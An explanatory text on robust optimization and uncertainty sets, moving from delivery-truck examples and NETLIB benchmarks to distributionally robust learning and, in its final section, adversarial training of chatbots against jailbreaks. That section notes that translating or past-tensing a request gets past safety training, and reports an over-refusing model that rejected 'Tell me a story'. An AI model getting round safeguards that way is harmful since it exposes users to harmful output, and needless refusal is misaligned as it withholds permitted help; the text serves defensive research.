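The box's reserve grows in proportion to the number of terms, but the other two reserves grow roughly with the square root of that number, because independent errors partly cancel. With nine or fewer equal terms, the ellipsoid would require a larger reserve than the box. Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore also use the part of the ellipsoid that lies inside the box, which never requires a larger reserve than either set alone.

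The difference between 42.9 and 33.9 kg comes from the probability bounds, not the shapes of the sets. When all the terms are equal, a ball of radius Ω and a budget of Ω√n require the same reserve, so the tighter bound would reduce the ellipsoid's reserve to 33.9 kg as well. If each error is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1 kg, a reserve of only about 19 kg keeps the chance of overloading near 1%.

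When the terms are unequal, the ellipsoid can do better. Ben-Tal and colleagues compare the sets on an invented investment problem with a bank deposit that pays 5% and 199 riskier assets with independent returns. The assets with higher expected returns also vary more, and the investor wants a profit that the portfolio has at most a 0.5% chance of missing. In the worst case, every risky asset returns less than the bank, so the box solution puts all the money in the bank and guarantees 5%. The budget set gives 10.1%, and the ball inside the box gives 12.0%. Both results are still conservative. In a simulation where each return was either the highest or the lowest possible, the actual risk was less than a tenth of the permitted level for the ball and about a fiftieth for the budget set. Shrinking the two sets until the simulated risk was just below 0.5% raised the profit to 14.7% for the ball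 and almost 14% for the budget set.

An uncertainty set can provide a guarantee even if it contains none of the outcomes that can occur. Suppose that every label is wrong by exactly 1 kg, up or down with equal probability. The squares of the 200 errors then always add up to 200, but the ball contains only errors whose squares add up to at most about 9.2. Every possible outcome therefore lies outside the set. The truck is still overloaded at most 1% of the time, because an overload requires the errors to add up in one particular direction, which random errors rarely do.

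### When pooling helps and when it does not

Bertsimas and Sim tested the budget set on a knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable selection from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item's weight could differ from its stated weight by up to 10%. Full protection reduced the value of the selection by 5.5%, while limiting the chance of exceeding the weight limit to 0.57% reduced it by only 1.54%. That probability corresponds to a budget of about 36.8, so the selection is also certain to stay within the weight limit if no more than 36 items deviate.

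They found a very different pattern in PILOT4, a linear program with about 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a public collection of test problems for optimisation software. Each constraint has at most 29 uncertain terms. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%, and accepting up to a 2.3% chance of violation in each constraint reduced that loss only to 6.90%.

One constraint of PILOT4, which Ben-Tal and colleagues print in full, helps to explain why. It has 27 uncertain coefficients, but only seven of them multiply nonzero variables in the nominal solution. For 27 coefficients, a 2.3% limit requires a budget of about 11.4, which covers all seven remaining terms, so the budget set requires the same reserve as the box. The seven terms are also very unequal, with the largest making up about half of their total, so their errors cancel only about as well as those of three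 equal terms would.

The solution of a linear program often sets many variables to zero, so counting the uncertain coefficients can overstate how much their errors will cancel. In the knapsack problem, by contrast, most of the items fit and their weights are similar.

Correlation has the same effect as having few errors. If the customers all use scales that read 1% too low, every parcel is heavier than its label and nothing cancels. Weaker links matter as well. Suppose that the 200 labels are each wrong by 1 kg, up or down, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two errors. The standard deviation of the total is

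$$\sqrt{200+200\times199\times0.1}\approx64.7\text{ kg}$$

instead of the 14.1 kg for independent errors. If the total is roughly normally distributed, a 1% chance of overloading now requires a reserve of about 150 kg, or three quarters of the box. A reserve of 33.9 kg would fail about 30% of the time.

An ellipsoidal uncertainty set can account for known correlations between errors. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) write its protection term as Ω times the standard deviation of the whole sum, calculated from the variances and correlations of the errors. This helps only if the correlation estimates are reliable.

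The probability limits also apply to one constraint at a time. If each of 410 constraints has a 2.3% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be close to 100%. Limiting each constraint's chance of failing to 1% divided by 410 keeps the overall chance to at most 1%, however the failures are related. This raises Ω only from 3.03 to 4.61, because the probability of failure falls so quickly as Ω increases. With many independent errors, extra reliability therefore sacrifices fairly little performance.

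### Small errors in real problems

Small data errors can make a nominal solution violate a constraint, whether they all push in the harmful direction or are random. In the PILOT4 constraint, seven uncertain terms subtract about 104,935 units from one exact term of about 104,958. The result must be at least 23.4, which the nominal solution meets exactly. If every uncertain coefficient is wrong by 0.1% in the harmful direction, the result falls by about 104.9 units, four and a half times the required amount. Random errors of up to 0.1% violate the constraint half of the time, and in 18% of cases the shortfall is more than one and a half times the required amount.

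Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how often small data errors cause nominal solutions to violate constraints in 90 NETLIB problems. They treated a coefficient as uncertain if it looked like a measurement, such as 8.598819, and as exact if it was a simple number such as 1. With errors of 0.01%, the nominal solutions of 13 problems violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its required value. In six of these, the violation was over 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%.

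Robust solutions removed these failures. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski protected the problems against errors of 0.1%, ten times as large as those in the test, the objective worsened by less than 1% in every case. Bertsimas and Sim's 7.11% loss in the objective for PILOT4 is much higher because they used a larger uncertainty set.

Cancelling errors can't be the main reason for the small loss in objective value in the NETLIB study. The 2002 survey by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski reports that the box and the ellipsoid gave fairly similar results, even though the box does not rely on probabilities. A more likely explanation is that these problems have many solutions that are almost equally good. The solver picks the one with the best nominal objective, even if it depends on enormous terms cancelling almost exactly, and accepting a slightly worse objective is enough to reach a more stable solution.

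Some problems have no such convenient alternative. The 2002 survey also describes an antenna made of 40 rings, in which the designer chooses how strongly to amplify each ring's signal to minimise sensitivity in unwanted directions while keeping it close to 1 in the desired ones. Assuming no errors, the nominal design has an unwanted sensitivity of 0.018, compared with 0.065 for the ellipsoidal design and 0.110 for the box design, which is about six times the nominal figure.

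However, no one could build the nominal antenna accurately enough to get the 0.018. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated amplification errors of up to 0.1%, its unwanted sensitivity rose to between 97 and 536, while the two robust designs hardly changed. The price of robustness is calculated assuming perfect data, so it may be large only because the robust design is compared with a result that nobody can achieve.

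A smaller example in the 2009 book compares nominal and robust plans by profit. A company makes two drugs from two raw materials that contain the same active ingredient. The second material is slightly cheaper per gram of ingredient, but its ingredient content can vary by 2%, compared with 0.5% for the first. The nominal plan uses only the second material and has a projected profit of \$8,820. The robust plan uses only the first and guarantees \$8,295, about 6% less. But if the second material contains less ingredient than expected, the nominal plan earns \$6,929, about 21% less than projected. A box uncertainty set is sensible here because only two numbers are uncertain, which leaves little chance for errors to offset each other.

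### Errors that are not random

The savings from the ellipsoid and the budget set depend on assumptions about how the errors arise. The exponential bound requires independent errors with a mean of zero, and Bertsimas and Sim's tighter bound also requires them to be symmetric. The bounds don't otherwise require a particular distribution, so they apply widely, but they give no guarantee when an adversary chooses the errors.

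If a dishonest customer sends all 200 parcels and understates each weight by 1 kg, the truck is 200 kg heavier than the labelled total, and a reserve of 33.9 kg is far too small. The budget set would still protect against a customer who can falsify only 33 labels, because its guarantee for up to Γ deviations doesn't depend on probabilities. To use it against an adversary, the firm has to base Γ on how many labels the adversary can change rather than how many are likely to be wrong.

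An attacker on an image classifier can change every pixel value at once. The usual uncertainty set is therefore a box, which lets each value change by up to ε. For example, if a linear classifier gives a weight of 1 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image, an attacker can shift its score by 3,072ε, while random changes of ε up or down shift it by only about 55ε (root mean square). A set designed for random changes would omit almost everything the attacker can do, so the large accuracy losses in adversarial training don't show that researchers overlooked a less conservative set from robust optimization.

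The bounds can fail even without an adversary when an optimiser selects parcels using the labels that contain the errors. Suppose 500 parcels each weigh exactly 20 kg, and each label independently reads 19 or 21 kg with equal probability. The firm picks the 200 parcels with the lightest labels. About 250 labels read 19 kg, so the firm will almost certainly fill the truck with parcels that each weigh 1 kg more than their labels. The total error is then 200 kg, the worst case in the box, even though the original errors were independent and symmetric.

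The bounds assume that the errors are random after the firm has seen the labels and made its choice. Ben-Tal and colleagues raise a related doubt about PILOT4. We may know from the measuring process how the recorded data vary around the true values, but a guarantee requires knowing how the true values vary around the recorded data. For a single problem with fixed but unknown data, they doubt that a distribution of true values makes sense. They also question what a small probability of failure means for a one-time decision, such as choosing a pension fund.

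Probabilistic assumptions are often reasonable in signal processing or a call centre, where the same kind of error recurs thousands of times, and ignoring them would waste performance. Where they are doubtful, a planner can estimate an uncertainty set from data, or protect against a set of probability distributions instead of relying on one. The doubts are most serious when a powerful optimiser searches for high scores under an imperfect measure, as can happen with uncertain reward functions, because the search favours options whose scores are too high by mistake.

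## Choosing the uncertainty set from data and removing needless conservatism

The 33.9 kg reserve on the delivery truck relied on the assumptions that label errors are independent, symmetric and never larger than 1 kg. A firm that has already weighed a few thousand parcels can build its uncertainty set from those measurements instead. Data can improve the set's size and shape, but some conservatism comes from how the problem is posed and remains however well the set fits.

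### Guarding against nearby distributions

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) protects against every probability distribution close to the one observed. It looks for the decision with the best worst-case average:

$$\min_x\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim Q}\big[h(x,\xi)\big]$$

Here x is the decision, ξ the uncertain data and h the cost function. The uncertainty set 𝒬 now contains distributions, and many papers call it an ambiguity set. It is usually a ball around the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n recorded cases a probability of 1/n. The shape of the ball depends on how we measure distance between distributions.

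An f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb E_P\big[f(q/p)\big],\qquad f\text{ convex},\; f(1)=0$$

Choosing f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With f(r) = (r − 1)² and a limit of δ, the worst-case average has a simple form, as long as no recorded case would need a negative weight:

$$\text{worst-case average}=\text{mean}+\sqrt{\delta}\times\text{standard deviation}$$

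If the recorded costs average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, a limit of δ = 0.04 raises the average to 104.

A divergence ball around the records contains only reweightings of them, so if the firm has never recorded a snowstorm, no distribution in the ball includes one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that a Kullback–Leibler ball around the records can never contain a continuous true distribution. The ball may still protect the firm, just as an ellipsoid can protect a truck without containing any error that can occur. With δ = z²/n, the formula above gives the mean plus z standard errors, an ordinary upper confidence limit for the cost of one fixed decision.

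The Wasserstein distance allows for outcomes that nobody has recorded. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(Q_1,Q_2)=\min_{\Pi}\;\mathbb E_{(\xi_1,\xi_2)\sim\Pi}\,\|\xi_1-\xi_2\|$$

The minimum is over all joint distributions Π whose marginals are Q₁ and Q₂. If the firm has recorded demand on 100 days, a Wasserstein ball of radius 2 allows demand to be 2 parcels higher every day or 200 parcels higher on a single day.

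*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) shows that such movements can raise the average cost above the recorded average by at most the radius times the steepest slope of the cost function. If one more parcel never adds more than \$3 to the cost, a radius of 2 adds at most \$6 to the average. This protection therefore favours decisions whose cost changes little when the data change.

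### How large the radius has to be

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive a radius for any stated confidence 1 − β. It requires the true distribution to have light tails, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare. For a large enough sample, the radius is

$$\varepsilon_n(\beta)=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)}$$

where m is the number of uncertain quantities, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on m and on the tails. With probability at least 1 − β, the ball contains the true distribution. The worst-case average is then an upper limit on the true average cost of whichever decision the optimiser picks.

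This radius shrinks slowly when many quantities are uncertain. Halving it takes four times as much data for one uncertain quantity but 1,024 times as much for ten. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that in practice the radius gives over-conservative solutions, partly because the constants are loose and partly because the formula doesn't use the recorded values. They recommend cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some data and tests the decisions on it.

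*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that having the true distribution inside the ball is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary, and that a much smaller radius often preserves it. The Wasserstein distance can equivalently be defined as the largest gap between two distributions' averages for any function whose slope never exceeds 1. To contain the true distribution, the ball must therefore allow for sampling errors in the averages of all these functions at once, including extremely irregular ones that no decision would produce. But the firm needs protection only for the cost functions of its own options. For one such function, the recorded average is typically wrong by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so a radius proportional to 1/√n can cover the error.

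Blanchet and colleagues, whose work Gao summarises, turned this idea into a rule. They look for the smallest ball that contains at least one distribution with the same best decision as the true one. Its radius shrinks like 1/√n, but their proof applies only in the limit of an ever larger sample with a fixed number of uncertain quantities. Gao proves a version for finite samples. Under suitable conditions and up to logarithmic factors, a radius of order 1/√n ensures with high probability that

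$$\text{true average cost}\;\le\;\text{worst-case average over the ball}+\text{a term of order }1/n$$

for all the decisions under consideration at once. With ten uncertain quantities and 10,000 records, and leaving out the constants, the older rule gives a radius of about 0.4 and the newer one 0.01.

These results assume that the records are independent draws from the distribution that will apply when the firm acts. If a new customer starts sending much heavier parcels, even a large set of old records gives little information about the change. A radius meant to cover such a shift should stay fixed as the sample grows.

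### Sets from tests, forecasts and the decision itself

A hypothesis test can also be used to build an uncertainty set from data. In *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014) combine the data with an assumption about the true distribution and a statistical test. The distributions that the test does not reject form a confidence region. The uncertainty set must then be large enough that any decision satisfying the constraint throughout the set also satisfies it with probability 1 − ϵ under the true distribution.

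For example, if the label errors are independent, the firm can apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With 100 recorded errors, the test at the 5% level rejects any distribution whose cumulative distribution function differs from the recorded one by more than about 0.136 at some point. With 10,000 errors, the limit is about 0.0136. Different tests produce sets of different shapes, which can reflect features such as skewed or correlated errors. In portfolio and queueing problems, Bertsimas and colleagues found that their sets clearly outperformed traditional ones, though each set's performance depended on the application.

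Many firms have a forecast for each new case as well as past records. Conformal prediction converts the forecast's past errors into a set. A score s measures how far the true value d is from the forecast for context z, such as the day of the week. The firm calculates the score for cases that it did not use to train the forecast, picks a cut-off η, and forms the set

$$U(z)=\{d:\;s(z,d)\le\eta\}$$

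With 99 calibration cases, using the 95th smallest score as the cutoff gives 95% coverage. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it is among the lowest 95 with 95% probability for any forecasting model.

This coverage is an average over contexts. If one day in twenty is a public holiday, a set that covers 97% of ordinary days and only 60% of holidays still reaches 95% overall. However, the selection problem that made the budget set fail does not affect coverage. A set that contains the errors of all 500 parcels protects the truck whichever 200 the optimiser selects, though it is larger than a set that covers only one load chosen in advance.

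*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) tested conformal sets on a knapsack problem. The resulting selections were worth 23.2% to 97.7% more than those of two methods that build sets from similar past cases, and nearly as much as selections based on the forecast alone. The experiments also suggest that it is better to improve the forecast before refining the set. Adding a second model to predict the size of the forecast's errors sometimes made the results worse, because that model was noisy.

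A conformal set can still have the wrong shape for the decision. A truck operator cares about the total weight of the load, but a set that limits each parcel's error separately includes combinations that a limit on the total would exclude. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) learns the flat faces of the set from data to make it tightest in the directions that affect the decision. The firm should learn the shape on one part of the data and choose the cut-off on another, since a shape fitted to the calibration cases would make their scores misleadingly small.

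Conformal calibration can also help choose a Wasserstein radius. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proposes the conformal correction as a starting value but cautions that it isn't a certified radius. The correction controls one quantile of the scores and doesn't ensure that the Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution.

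### Wasserstein balls in neural network training

Ordinary adversarial training is already a form of DRO. Limiting the change to every image by ε amounts to using a Wasserstein ball that counts the largest movement instead of the average one. Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, limit the average instead, and replace the strict limit with a penalty:

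$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{z_0}\big[\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)\big],\qquad \varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\max_z\big\{L(\theta,z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

The attacker may change an example z₀ into any z, but incurs a penalty of γ times c, where c measures the size of the change and is typically the squared distance. If the loss rises at a constant slope g, the best attack moves the example by g/(2γ) and raises the loss, net of the penalty, by g²/(4γ). With γ = 1, an example with slope 2 moves by 1 unit and one with slope 0.2 moves by only 0.1. The attack therefore concentrates on the examples where the model is most sensitive.

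The penalty also makes the attack easier to solve. When the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the expression inside the maximum has a single peak, and gradient steps reliably find it. Projected gradient descent has no such assurance on an ordinary network. For any γ, the worst-case average loss within radius ρ is at most

$$\gamma\rho+\mathbb E\big[\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)\big]$$

which gives a certificate after training, once a margin for sampling error is added. The method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, much like other adversarial training.

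A large γ means little robustness, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate changes. It also requires smooth units instead of ReLU units. Because it bounds an average loss, it can't be compared directly with certified accuracy, which counts individual images with a proof.

### When reweighting changes nothing

Divergence balls have a serious weakness in classification. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) shows that guarding against the distributions in them can produce the same classifier that ordinary training aims for.

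An example is either right or wrong, so the most harmful reweighting just moves weight from the correct examples to the incorrect ones. For the squared divergence used above, a classifier with error rate e has a worst-case error rate of

$$e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)}$$

until this reaches 100%. With δ = 1, an ordinary error rate of 5% becomes about 27%, and one of 10% becomes 40%. The worst case looks much more alarming, but it ranks the two classifiers in the same order. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds for every f-divergence ball.

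Training minimises a smooth loss because the error rate has no useful gradient. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the robust problem still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With limited data and two classes, a solution of the robust problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

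The objection depends on the adversary being able to reweight each example separately. It does not apply to Wasserstein balls that alter the inputs, or to sets that reweight whole groups of examples. If the adversary can only make one group more common, two classifiers with the same overall error rate can have very different worst cases, depending on which group their errors fall in. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the set with assumptions about how the distribution might shift.

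### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this kind of restriction to neural networks. In group DRO, the uncertainty set contains every mixture of a few known groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

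They tested it on images with misleading patterns. In Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the model has to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show a blond man.

Each cell gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

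| Images and training | Usual regularisation | Strong weight penalty | Best settings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 97.3 / 60.0 | 95.7 / 21.3 | 97.0 / 63.7 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 97.4 / 76.9 | 96.6 / 84.6 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA, ordinary | 94.8 / 41.1 | 95.8 / 37.8 | 94.9 / 47.8 |
| CelebA, group DRO | 94.7 / 41.1 | 93.5 / 86.7 | 92.9 / 88.9 |

With the usual regularisation, group DRO did not help on CelebA. The network was large enough to memorise the training images, so the training loss fell to almost zero in every group, and the model failed only on new images. Such a model already minimises both the average loss and the worst group's loss on the training set, which left group DRO nothing to improve.

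A strong penalty on large weights prevents the network from memorising every training example, so it makes some training errors. On Waterbirds, ordinary training then got many of the rarest cases wrong, and its worst-group accuracy on the training images fell to 35.7%. Group DRO kept it at 97.5%, and most of this accuracy carried over to new images. Stopping training early had a similar effect. Sagawa and colleagues improved the results further by adding C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g training images, since small groups lose more accuracy on new images.

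At the best settings, group DRO gained 27.7 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 41.1 on CelebA, and lost 3.5 and 2.0 points of average accuracy. It added less than 5% to the training time. Both the accuracy loss and the added time are much smaller than those adversarial training usually causes, probably because the uncertainty set allows only the shares of four groups to change.

Later work found that simpler methods achieve much of the gain. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tuned ordinary training over a wide range of settings and picked the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. It reached 79.7% on CelebA, compared with the 47.8% in the table. Training after discarding images until all groups were the same size reached 85.6%, against 86.9% for group DRO, and was about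 seven times as fast. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, a language task, where it scored 78.0% and the next best method 69.6%. Choosing settings without group labels in the validation data lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy by an average of 14.9 points across four datasets. Group labels therefore matter at least as much for choosing a model as for training it.

The uncertainty set can also be too narrow. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, because its set allows the groups' shares to change but not the images within a group. Adding a small Wasserstein ball around each group, with a larger radius for smaller groups, raised worst-group accuracy to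 72.1% and lowered average accuracy by only 1.1 points. On the original CelebA test, the wider set did not reduce worst-group or average accuracy.

Label errors in Waterbirds make differences of a few points between methods less meaningful. Jo and colleagues note that three landbird species are labeled as waterbirds. Correcting these labels raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%, a larger change than most gaps between competing methods.

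The best radius may differ between groups, and a separate training run for every combination would take far too long. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, let the training algorithm adjust the radii. An inner problem trains the last layer of the network for the worst case within the current radii. An outer problem changes the radii and the earlier layers to reduce the worst group's loss on validation data. They report significantly better worst-group predictions when the groups' shares and the minority images both shift. But radii learned this way reflect only the shifts in the validation data, so that data would have to include blond men with glasses for the radii to reflect that shift.

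### Guarantees with room for improvement

A well-fitted uncertainty set doesn't remove all conservatism. In neural networks, loose interval bounds add more. In robust optimization, a solver may return a decision that could be improved without weakening the guarantee.

Suppose the delivery firm can also use a toll road that scores 75 on clear roads, 60 in heavy traffic and 60 when the bridge closes. The ring road always scores 60, so both roads have the same worst score, and a solver that optimizes only the worst case may return either one. The toll road never scores lower than the ring road, and its average is 67.5 instead of 60.

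In *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, Iancu and Trichakis (2014) call a worst-case solution Pareto robustly optimal if no other is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. Such a solution can be found in two steps. The first computes the best worst-case value. The second keeps that value as a constraint and maximises an average that gives every scenario some weight. A dominated solution can't maximise this average, because the solution that dominates it has a higher one. For linear problems with a continuous uncertainty set, the second step can instead maximise performance at a single point inside the set, away from its boundary. The second step takes a little more computing and has no other drawback.

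### Decisions that can wait

Robust optimization normally fixes every decision before the uncertain data are known, which is too strict if some decisions can wait. The two depots, for example, needed 200 units between them because either might face the whole demand of 100. If the firm can keep the stock in a central warehouse and ship it after the orders arrive, 100 units give the same guarantee over the same uncertainty set.

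An adjustable formulation replaces the later decisions with rules that depend on what the firm has learned. Searching over all possible rules is usually intractable, so planners often consider only linear ones, such as a fixed amount plus a multiple of each observed demand. The best linear rule does at least as well as the best fixed decision, because a fixed decision is a linear rule with all the multiples set to zero. Here the linear rule "ship what each depot orders" is the best of all possible rules. The firm gets the saving only if the information arrives in time to act on it.

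### One worst case for each constraint

When decisions can't wait, the firm may still be able to relax the requirement that every constraint hold in every scenario. *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and den Hertog, 2018) traces much of robust optimization's conservatism to this requirement and to handling each constraint separately. The limit on total demand didn't help the two depots because their constraints were handled separately.

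They replace the separate requirements with a single limit on the expected total violation:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E_P\Big[\sum_i\max\{0,\;b_i-a_i^{\top}x\}\Big]\le\alpha$$

Here b_i is the uncertain demand in constraint i, and a_i^⊤x is the amount the decision supplies. The set 𝒫 contains all distributions with a given range, mean and mean absolute deviation. For uncertain demands, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the lowest value, the mean and the highest value, which keeps the problem linear.

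Suppose each of the two depots faces a demand between 0 and 100 units, with a mean of 50 and a mean absolute deviation of 20. The worst distribution gives probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% to demands of 0, 50 and 100. A depot that stocks 80 units then has a 20% chance of falling 20 units short, so its expected shortage is 4 units. If the firm accepts an expected total shortage of 8 units, it can reduce its total stock from 200 to 160.

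On some of the NETLIB test problems, full protection against 1% errors worsened the objective by more than 4%. Roos and den Hertog found solutions that avoided over half of the violation while worsening the objective by only 0.1%. Their method also works when no solution satisfies every constraint in every scenario. But its guarantee is weaker, because a large shortage can still occur on any single day. That may be acceptable for a firm that restocks its depots every week, but not for an engineer designing a bridge.

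### Regret and targets

The objective itself can also make a solution conservative. Worst-case cost gives great weight to scenarios that are bad for every option, even though the choice may hardly matter there. Regret measures how far a decision falls short of the best one for the scenario that occurs. For the original three routes:

| Route | Clear roads | Heavy traffic | Bridge closes | Largest regret |
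|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 6 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| City centre | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Ring road | 36 | 20 | 0 | 36 |

Minimising the largest regret selects the city centre, with an average score of 72.8, instead of the ring road, with 60.0. However, it does not directly guarantee any score, and the choice can depend on options that the firm would never use. For example, adding a route that scores 30, 100 and 10 raises the best score in heavy traffic to 100. The largest regret is then 50 for the city centre and 40 for the ring road, so the firm would switch to the ring road.

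Robust satisficing starts from a target instead of a radius. Zhao and colleagues combine it with conformal scores. The firm names an acceptable cost τ and looks for the decision with the smallest k such that

$$a(x,d)-\tau\;\le\;k\,s(d,\hat d)\qquad\text{for every }d$$

where a is the cost, d the true value and d̂ the forecast. The decision meets the target if the forecast is right, and the overrun grows by at most k for each unit of forecast error. A manager may find it easier to name an acceptable cost than a radius.

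This doesn't make protection free. Zhao and colleagues prove that, when only the objective is uncertain and some regularity conditions hold, targets and conformal radii lead to the same family of decisions. The correspondence also shows how fast the price rises with the level of coverage:

$$\text{extra worst-case cost per unit of coverage}=\frac{k}{\text{density of the scores at the cut-off}}$$

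Large scores are rare, so the density is usually low where coverage is already high. If the scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the density is 0.1 at 90% coverage and 0.01 at 99%. For the same k, a small increase in coverage reduces performance ten times as much at 99% as at 90%.

### A procedure for choosing a set

1. State the requirement and what could break it. If an adversary causes the deviations, base the set on what the adversary can change.
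2. Decide whether the future will resemble the records. If so, let the radius shrink as data accumulate. If not, name the shifts that seem plausible, such as changes in the shares of known groups, and keep the radius fixed.
3. Match the shape to the decision, and leave out combinations that cannot occur or that no longer call for the same answer, such as altered images whose correct label has changed.
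4. Set the size by conformal calibration or cross-validation, using data that played no part in choosing the shape.
5. Before shrinking the set to save performance, check whether some decisions can wait and whether every constraint really has to hold in every scenario. Then run the second optimisation among the worst-case solutions.
6. Solve the problem for several radii and plot nominal performance against the share of failures on fresh data. Choose the smallest radius that meets the requirement, and report the set along with the guarantee.

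## What adversarial training costs language models

For photographs, a small radius roughly limits the set to images with the same correct label. No measure of distance between sentences does this as well, so researchers who train chatbots against attacks have to build their uncertainty sets differently. While an image classifier has to keep its answer when an attacker alters the input, a chatbot has to avoid giving a harmful answer however the attacker words the request. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse.

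### Why text has no agreed radius

The simplest way to measure the distance between two prompts is to count the words that differ. "How do I kill my process?" and "How do I kill my neighbour?" differ by one word, but a chatbot should refuse only the second. A guarantee that it responds in the same way to every prompt within one word of the second question would require over-refusal, because the chatbot would have to refuse the harmless question too.

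A radius of one word is also too small. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that attackers can get past safety training by translating a request or putting it in the past tense, which changes the wording but not the aim. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar conflict in images, but in text it appears at the smallest possible radius.

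Text is also harder to search. Language models read it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker who can add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ choices, and gradient steps can't move smoothly between them because nothing lies halfway between two tokens. Researchers have used four kinds of uncertainty set to deal with this:

| Uncertainty set | What the attacker changes | What limits the set |
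|---|---|---|
| Altered prompts | the words of a harmful request | the length of the addition, or the time spent searching |
| Word embeddings | the numbers that represent each token | a radius around each token |
| Internal activations | the numbers that the network computes from the prompt | a radius at chosen layers |
| Generated prompts | the whole prompt, which another model writes | what the other model tends to write |

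### Altered prompts and word embeddings

An early method called R2D2 searched for harmful additions to prompts during training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that each attacked example took 2,565 forward passes through the network and 5 backward passes. The trained model also refused "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful training prompts were also commands, but told the story when the request began with "Could you please". It answered harmful requests phrased that way too, so the over-refusal brought little protection.

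Xhonneux and colleagues moved the search to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Their method, CAT, lets an attack shift the embedding of each token i by δ_i, where the length of δ_i is at most ε. Embeddings vary continuously, so gradient steps work again. The training loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(a\mid u)$$

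Here x is a harmful request, r is a refusal, h is a harmful answer, u is an ordinary request, and a is a good answer to u. The attack picks δ to make the harmful answer more likely. Training then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The last term keeps the model from refusing everything.

With ten attack steps, each example takes 20 passes instead of 2,570, and Xhonneux and colleagues report that the whole training run takes at least 299 times less computation. In a variant of the method, a one-step attack gave similar robustness and slightly worse performance. By contrast, in the image experiments of Mądry and colleagues, a network trained against a one-step attack had no robustness to a stronger one.

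The embedding set excludes attacks that add words, because it only covers shifts to tokens already in the prompt. The training still helps against these attacks. For example, when another language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt, the attack succeeded on 10% of requests to a model trained with CAT and 40% of requests to the one trained with R2D2. Unlike the ellipsoid's protection of the truck, this protection is supported only by experiments, not by a theorem.

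The radius is a fraction of the average embedding's length, between 0.05 and 0.1 for the five models in the study. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of a small model with radii from 0.00125 to 0.3 and different loss settings. The versions ranged from slightly more capable than the original but less robust, to very robust but useless.

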